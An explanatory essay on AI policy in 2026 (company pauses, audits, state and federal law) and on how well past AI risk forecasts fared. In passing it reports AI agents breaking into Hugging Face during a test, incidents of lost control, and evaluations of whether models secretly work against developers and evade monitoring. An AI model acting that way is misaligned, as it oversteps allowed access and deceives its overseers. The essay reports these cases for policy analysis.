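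Companies can also withdraw promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the model of a race in which a narrow lead discourages caution. Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model, even though it says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to its behavior, which in this case was more cautious than the policy required.

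### Why employees asked the government to slow them down

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Amodei signed it, as did co-founders and chief scientists of several companies. Critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why an industry that could stop its own work wanted the government to stop it.

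The usual argument against pausing alone is that a company that stops falls behind while its rivals continue, so the world gains little safety. A report summarised by Fudan University makes this argument and proposes that well-funded developers in several countries all pause on the same conditions, with checks. The argument is weaker for safeguards that cost little and for short delays, since six weeks won't ruin a company that leads by several months. But it explains why a company might want a law that slows everyone and still refuse to slow down alone.

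In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects AI to bring great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time if it can't.

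### What a waiting period would achieve

That essay, which Amodei published on 30 November, contains Anthropic's current commitments. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. It did so mainly to protect its next model from theft and improve the model's alignment, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

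The effect of these waits depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about one every 11 weeks.

Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. If staff must wait 14 days to use it, the work they do with the old model in that time would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by just over two days in every 77. With a 90-day wait, the next model would appear after 77 days, before the company could use the current one for research, so the AI that helped with the research would always be at least one generation behind. That could seriously weaken the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. However, Amodei's proposal covers only models that are significantly more powerful than earlier ones, and a company might argue that a small update doesn't count.

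The six-week delay is a one-off. If time horizons double every four months, it leaves the company's horizon about 21% shorter than it would have been, and the gap stays at 21%. The actual loss should be less because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue. How the company uses the time matters more. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving abilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

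Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date, but investors don't know whether six weeks was enough.

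OpenAI answered Amodei on the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower number is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

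OpenAI's chief scientist admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Later training could also make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity. OpenAI proposes using other tests as well, but hasn't explained who would enforce the limits.

### Whether outsiders can check the companies

In September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

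The accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it gave four outside organisations access to its laboratories. One, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

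Evaluators with access to a company's systems can find faults the company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. But Mowshowitz says companies aren't giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that required risk reports will achieve much if companies can write one version for the law and follow another. Even when an evaluator publishes a worrying report, the company decides whether to stop.

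### When legal duties begin

The table counts how many new models would appear before each date if one came out every 11 weeks from early December 2026.

| Rule or forecast | Date | New models before then |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | In force |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary |
| New York's law on frontier AI | 1 January 2027 | None |
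| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | About 5 |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | At least 5 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | About 8 |
| Panel's 50% chance that a major government has restricted a release | By 2030 | 15 to 19 |
| US federal law on frontier AI | No date | Unknown |

The delays in Europe matter less than they seem to for the most severe dangers, because the duties that the EU has put off to December 2027 and August 2028 concern what people use AI for. The Commission's powers over the models themselves began in August 2026 and include the power to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. All the dates for laws in the table fall before 2029, so existing laws can affect most of the five-year period, although a completely new law might take longer than that to arrive.

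Counting releases exaggerates the problem because a good law doesn't need rewriting for every model. It can require a safety test before each release and let a regulator update the test. But counting releases also understates the problem, because rules that apply only at release don't cover what happens earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess the risks before they train a model and before they use it internally.

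A start date for a rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check compliance. METR spent eleven weeks assessing research at Anthropic, as long as the average interval between Fable model releases. If a regulator's audits took that long, its staff would finish auditing one model just as the next came out, so the regulator would need a separate team for each company.

Courts and politicians can change AI rules before or after the rules take effect. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Utah bill would have made large developers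 publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Enforcement can sometimes begin without a new law. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general calls 80 incidents of lost control. The case may take years, but the threat of damages could make companies more careful before it ends.

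### What the new US Congress can do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, is rewriting it to extend incident reporting and require audits of research in which AI improves AI. Her version would let states keep stricter laws, but her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

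Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him. He could block a federal law until his term ends in January 2029. At the recent rate, about ten more models would have appeared by then.

AI regulation has some support in both parties. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz, a leading Republican senator, hopes the parties will agree on "addressing catastrophic risk". But the Democrats formed a working group on AI three years ago, and Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper says there hasn't been enough progress since.

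### Whether warnings bring action

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a test of how people respond to a warning when nobody has died. OpenAI announced a pause about five weeks later, and the White House accord followed after 11 weeks. The break-in may not have caused both responses, since more than a thousand employees were already asking for a slowdown in July. Still, companies acted first, and Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by December, which supports the forecasters who expect rules to arrive late.

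Governments can move faster when they already have the legal power to act. On 12 June, the US government used its export-control powers to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after Anthropic published the models' system card and a month before the break-in. Officials therefore don't always wait for an accident or a new law. Because the directive came after the models' release, it didn't count as a release restriction in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which had closed two days before the directive.

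The median expert in that survey gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected early action thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed that AI was already dangerous enough for such a restriction. Those who expected later action thought this kind of voluntary restraint would replace government action. If the second group is right, a company's pause could make the public safer for a few months but reduce the pressure for a law.

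The panel seems to expect governments to respond to test results or smaller incidents, as the US did in June, rather than wait for many deaths. Its answers imply only about a 15% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Even if every such event led to a restriction, at least 35 points of the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030 would have to come from cases without such an event. This calculation is approximate.

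One restriction might not help much, though. A government could fulfil the forecast by delaying a single model for a month while other companies continued as before. Some dangers, such as an epidemic started by a single attack, may also come without useful warning.

### How hasty rules could do harm

Rules written in a hurry can give one official too much power. The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would require companies to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department's head would decide what counts as "advanced" and have complete access to the companies' systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. An official could use these powers to stop a dangerous project, but also to favour a political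 ally or take control of the most capable models.

Power may also become concentrated under weak rules, because a few companies could end up with the most capable AI and decide for themselves how to use it. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent this. But competition also gives companies a reason to shorten testing, so a government that protects competition may still need to set minimum standards.

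Companies might also write rules that suit themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to gain control over its own regulation. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually do this slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate about AI is public. Rules can also burden small companies more, because large ones can better afford lawyers and audits. This objection is weak against the FRONTIER Act, since few small firms can pay for 10^26 calculations, but stronger against a mix of state laws that apply to any firm with a chatbot.

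A bad rule can also be hard to replace. An earlier proposal in Congress would have stopped states from passing their own AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At a rate of one new model every 11 weeks, about 14 models would come out in that time.

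Restrictions may weaken defence as well. An order that bars all foreigners from a model also bars the security staff of a British hospital, who might have used it to find flaws in their software. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the hospital had to wait a year for the American model, criminals might have an equally capable Chinese one by then. Letting hospitals and banks use a model before the public does would avoid much of this problem, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and hackers could steal an approved user's password.

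## How earlier short-term warnings turned out

In February 2018, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, helped write a report warning about how people might misuse AI. Both are now at Anthropic and give similar warnings about the next few years. The 2018 report looked about five years ahead, so we can compare it with what happened.

### Misuse of AI, 2018 to 2023

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered only technology that had been demonstrated in research or seemed plausible within five years. They expected that, unless defenders responded, familiar attacks would become cheaper and more common and new kinds would appear. They also expected attacks to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

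People gave this forecast different deadlines. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave it as "the next decade". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, said "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*.

Most of what the warning about computer crime predicted took longer than five years. One predicted attack came quickly, in 2019, when criminals used a cloned voice to trick a British energy firm into sending them €220,000, according to its insurer. But ChatGPT came out only three months before the five years ended, and cheap automated attacks came later still. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to go after targets that weren't previously worth the effort. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies in autumn 2026, for about $50 each, fits that description. They also suggested that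 criminals would automate their conversations with ransomware victims, but in October 2026 one gang was still telling a victim to wait until it had "capacity".

The warnings about physical attacks seem overstated so far. The report described hypothetical attacks in which a cleaning robot carried a bomb to a finance minister or one person launched many armed drones at once. No terrorist seems to have carried out either kind of attack with AI. Cheap drones kill many people in wars, but human pilots still steer most of them.

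Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios weren't definitive forecasts. They also left out mass unemployment and races between developers, so their record isn't evidence for or against the view that rivalry and social strain multiply the danger.

### Tension between the United States and China, 2020 to 2025

A forecast from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) comes closer to that view. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, described three possible worlds in 2025:

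- US–China tension rises while the AI industry booms, and economic and security goals keep colliding.
- Tension rises while the AI industry declines and comes to depend on military money.
- Tension falls while the AI industry booms with a remote, global workforce.

About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast measurable signs of each world, such as trade and visas. Page and colleagues compared these forecasts with a projection of past trends. They concluded that the two worlds with rising tension were the most likely but couldn't yet choose between them.

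The scenario with rising tension and an AI boom roughly matches what happened. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips from 2022, and in 2025 the two countries briefly put tariffs of over 100% on each other's goods. One detail of the scenario, deep divisions between the AI industry and the US Defense Department, was wrong for 2025. In July of that year, four leading AI companies accepted Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

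The forecasters correctly predicted that tension between the US and China would rise, but partly for the wrong reasons. They expected trade between the two countries to be $505 billion in 2021, far below the trend projection of $647 billion, but it was more than $650 billion. Tension rose anyway, which shows that a single figure such as trade volume can be a poor measure of rivalry.

CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* reports that the forecasters did better than trend projections on 16 early questions, with about half the average error (0.28 against 0.54 on its scale). Some forecasters could have seen part of the data before answering, however. The forecasters expected funding for facial recognition and negative press coverage of it to stay on trend, but both fell below trend.

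The exercise supports the claim that people can foresee rivalry five years ahead, but more tension was easy to predict in 2020, during a trade war and a pandemic. None of the questions covered whether tension combined with better AI would do more harm.

### British forecasts to 2025 and 2027

The British government's 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is easier to grade, because it defines words such as "unlikely" as ranges of probability.

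| Claim about the period to 2025 | Stated probability | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work | Didn't happen, but came close |
| Open models overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | They stayed months behind | Didn't happen |
| AI progress slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | Time horizons grew faster than before | Didn't happen |
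| Physical supplies still hinder sophisticated attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | No sophisticated AI-assisted physical attack came to light | Probably right |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None given | Fraud and hacking did more measurable damage | Probably wrong |

The paper's predictions about what AI would not do by 2025 were mostly accurate. Its broadest claim, that AI would amplify existing dangers more than create new ones, also seems right. Its weakest forecast was about politics.

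In January 2024 the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, made the stronger claim that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years. Its count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 the following year, but the total number of incidents it helped with stayed at about 430. That supports the prediction about damage better than the one about frequency. The counts don't show how many attackers used AI, so AI may not have caused the rise.

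In May 2025 the agency judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The attack system that Google described in November 2026 found and exploited flaws without human help. If its attacks count as advanced, the forecast was wrong by a few weeks. One miss wouldn't make it a bad forecast, since "unlikely" on the British scale can mean a chance of about one in three.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

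In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual risk report ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk for the next two years. About three billion people were due to vote in that time, and the report warned that false information could undermine the legitimacy of the governments they elected.

The technique was used that same month, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won anyway, and regulators fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

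There is little sign that such fakes decided an election that year. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They thought people could usually have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. The most serious possible exception is Romania, where the constitutional court cancelled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. But those reports were mainly about networks of accounts and hidden payments to influencers, not deepfakes.

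The warning was therefore right about the technology but probably overstated the harm. It is less useful for predicting elections after 2026, because fake recordings are a different tool from the long, personal conversations in which AI has since beaten champion debaters.

### How well forecasters predicted AI's abilities

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, provides a better test because its 169 participants gave probabilities. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

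| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1-in-32,000 chance of getting them all. They weren't, since the same advances improved AI on every test, but even so, those probabilities imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four. The superforecasters were either very unlucky or underestimated AI.

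The experts and superforecasters both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The institute's later panel made a similar mistake about AI. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. That makes the jump less impressive, but a model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right only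 about 5% of the time. If several such models were tested, the chance that at least one would do so is higher.

People who expected fast progress forecast more accurately. The 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey about 2025 were mostly junior, and half expected AI to do every task better than people by 2030. The table gives some results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

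| What they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

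Survey respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar dangers to "High", which it did. Forecasting well one year didn't guarantee doing so the next. Cotra came third in this survey, but by March 2026 she thought her January forecasts for the year were much too low.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error and predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

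The grade depends on how one calculates it. The mean across individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace predicted in the project's published graph. That graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace predicted in a corrected version.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. At 75%, a year's worth of events in the scenario takes 16 months. The increase isn't clear evidence that AI had sped up, because they had meanwhile dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for tests in mid-2025.

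One of the scenario's most important numbers now looks nearly right. In the scenario, AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 1.7. The scenario was less accurate about politics and society. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. China also hasn't merged its companies' AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

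Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covered almost exactly five years from August 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years up to 2025. That is high praise for a forecast made before ChatGPT, but the writer later worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. That error matters for his case for racing, because a country can't keep a comfortable lead if anyone can download a model nearly as good as its best.

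### Whether people underestimate abilities and overestimate harm

These cases partly fit a pattern in which people underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate the harm that will result. There is good evidence that superforecasters and broad expert panels underestimated AI's abilities, but not that the AI Futures Project did. Both errors occurred in biology, where AI matched expert virologists sooner than forecasters expected but helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected.

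Much less evidence supports the second half. Few of the old warnings about harm came with probabilities, and the clearest exaggeration concerned elections. The harm from computer crime that Brundage and colleagues expected did arrive, but a few years late.

Both errors have understandable causes. Forecasters can miss how quickly a growth rate compounds. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of a forecast by Cotra. The forecast assumed that AI methods would become 30% more efficient each year, but the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243. Forecasters may also forget some of the steps between an AI being able to cause harm and the harm happening.

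The two errors can also cancel out, which makes them hard to notice. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 25% chance of gaining a dangerous ability within five years and assumes that disaster would certainly follow, so she puts the chance of disaster at 25%. Suppose also that the ability is actually certain to arrive, but disaster requires three further steps, each with a 60% chance. The true chance of disaster is then 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so her forecast is nearly right although both parts are badly wrong. Correcting only her estimate of AI's abilities would raise the forecast to 100%, while correcting only her assumption about the later steps would lower it to about 5%. People who revise a forecast after a surprise about AI's abilities should therefore check their assumptions about the later steps as well.

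### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Eighteen days after the New Hampshire calls, US regulators ruled that existing law banned unrequested calls with AI-generated voices. The same month, 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive AI content in elections.

A year without harm is weaker evidence against a warning when people acted to prevent the harm. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or a false alarm. If it is sound, the chance of harm within a year is 40% without action and 10% with action. If it is a false alarm, the chance is 2% either way. After a year without harm, the probability that the warning was sound falls from 50% to 38% if nobody acted, but only to 48% if people did.

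It is hard to tell whether a warning was wrong or prevention worked, and that difficulty can become an excuse for every failed warning. To judge whether prevention worked, we can look at places it didn't reach. The companies' promises in 2024 couldn't stop anyone from making fakes with open models, and many countries had no effective rules. If deepfakes had been powerful enough to decide elections, the damage should have appeared where these protections were missing. Prevention therefore probably explains only part of why the predicted damage didn't occur. Its effect on biological weapons is harder to judge, since nobody knows how many people would have tried to make one if AI models had answered all their questions.

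### Claims that can't fail

Some warnings can be defended whatever happens. The British paper said synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, which would remain true even if the proportion were tiny. It also predicted "unanticipated risks", which arise in most five-year periods. Brundage and colleagues predicted more attacks if defences were inadequate. A rise in attacks would seem to confirm this, but a defender of the prediction can explain the absence of a rise by concluding that defences were adequate.

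Rankings of risks also can't be proved wrong, because they only compare dangers and don't predict a specific event. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows that experts in 2022 ranked economic confrontation between states ninth over the next decade. By 2026 it ranked first over the next two years, but that doesn't show whether the experts of 2022 were wrong.

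The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Even clear forecasts are informative only if we know how hard they were to get right, because a 48% success rate is excellent for surprising events but poor for obvious ones. If the forecasts had come with probabilities, readers could check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

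### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Sceptics are right that ChatGPT has been available for four years without an AI catastrophe. That record is strong evidence against claims that disaster was almost certain by now, but little evidence against smaller probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe were 53% each year, there would still be a 5% chance of four years without one, so by the usual 95% standard the record rules out only annual chances above 53%. Ruling out an annual chance of 0.3% in the same way would take almost 1,000 years without a catastrophe.

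Quiet years also give little evidence for one main view over another. Four quiet years in a row are only 1.12 times as likely with an annual hazard of 0.2% as with one of 3%. The models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026, so even a much longer record would describe a danger that has since changed.

Scoring forecasters doesn't solve this problem. If one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, the usual penalty (the square of the error) is 0.000001 for the first and 0.0009 for the second. Luck on a single question about test scores would outweigh that difference. In the tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

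The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk of catastrophe. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI's abilities are still a reason to distrust their low estimates of how fast AI will improve. The next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

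Near misses can be more informative than years without a catastrophe because they happen more often than catastrophes do. Aviation authorities can study a crowded airport before any collision by counting how often planes come too close. Counting break-ins by AI agents during tests could serve the same purpose, but only if companies report all of them. Otherwise, the count may rise only because companies are reporting more honestly.
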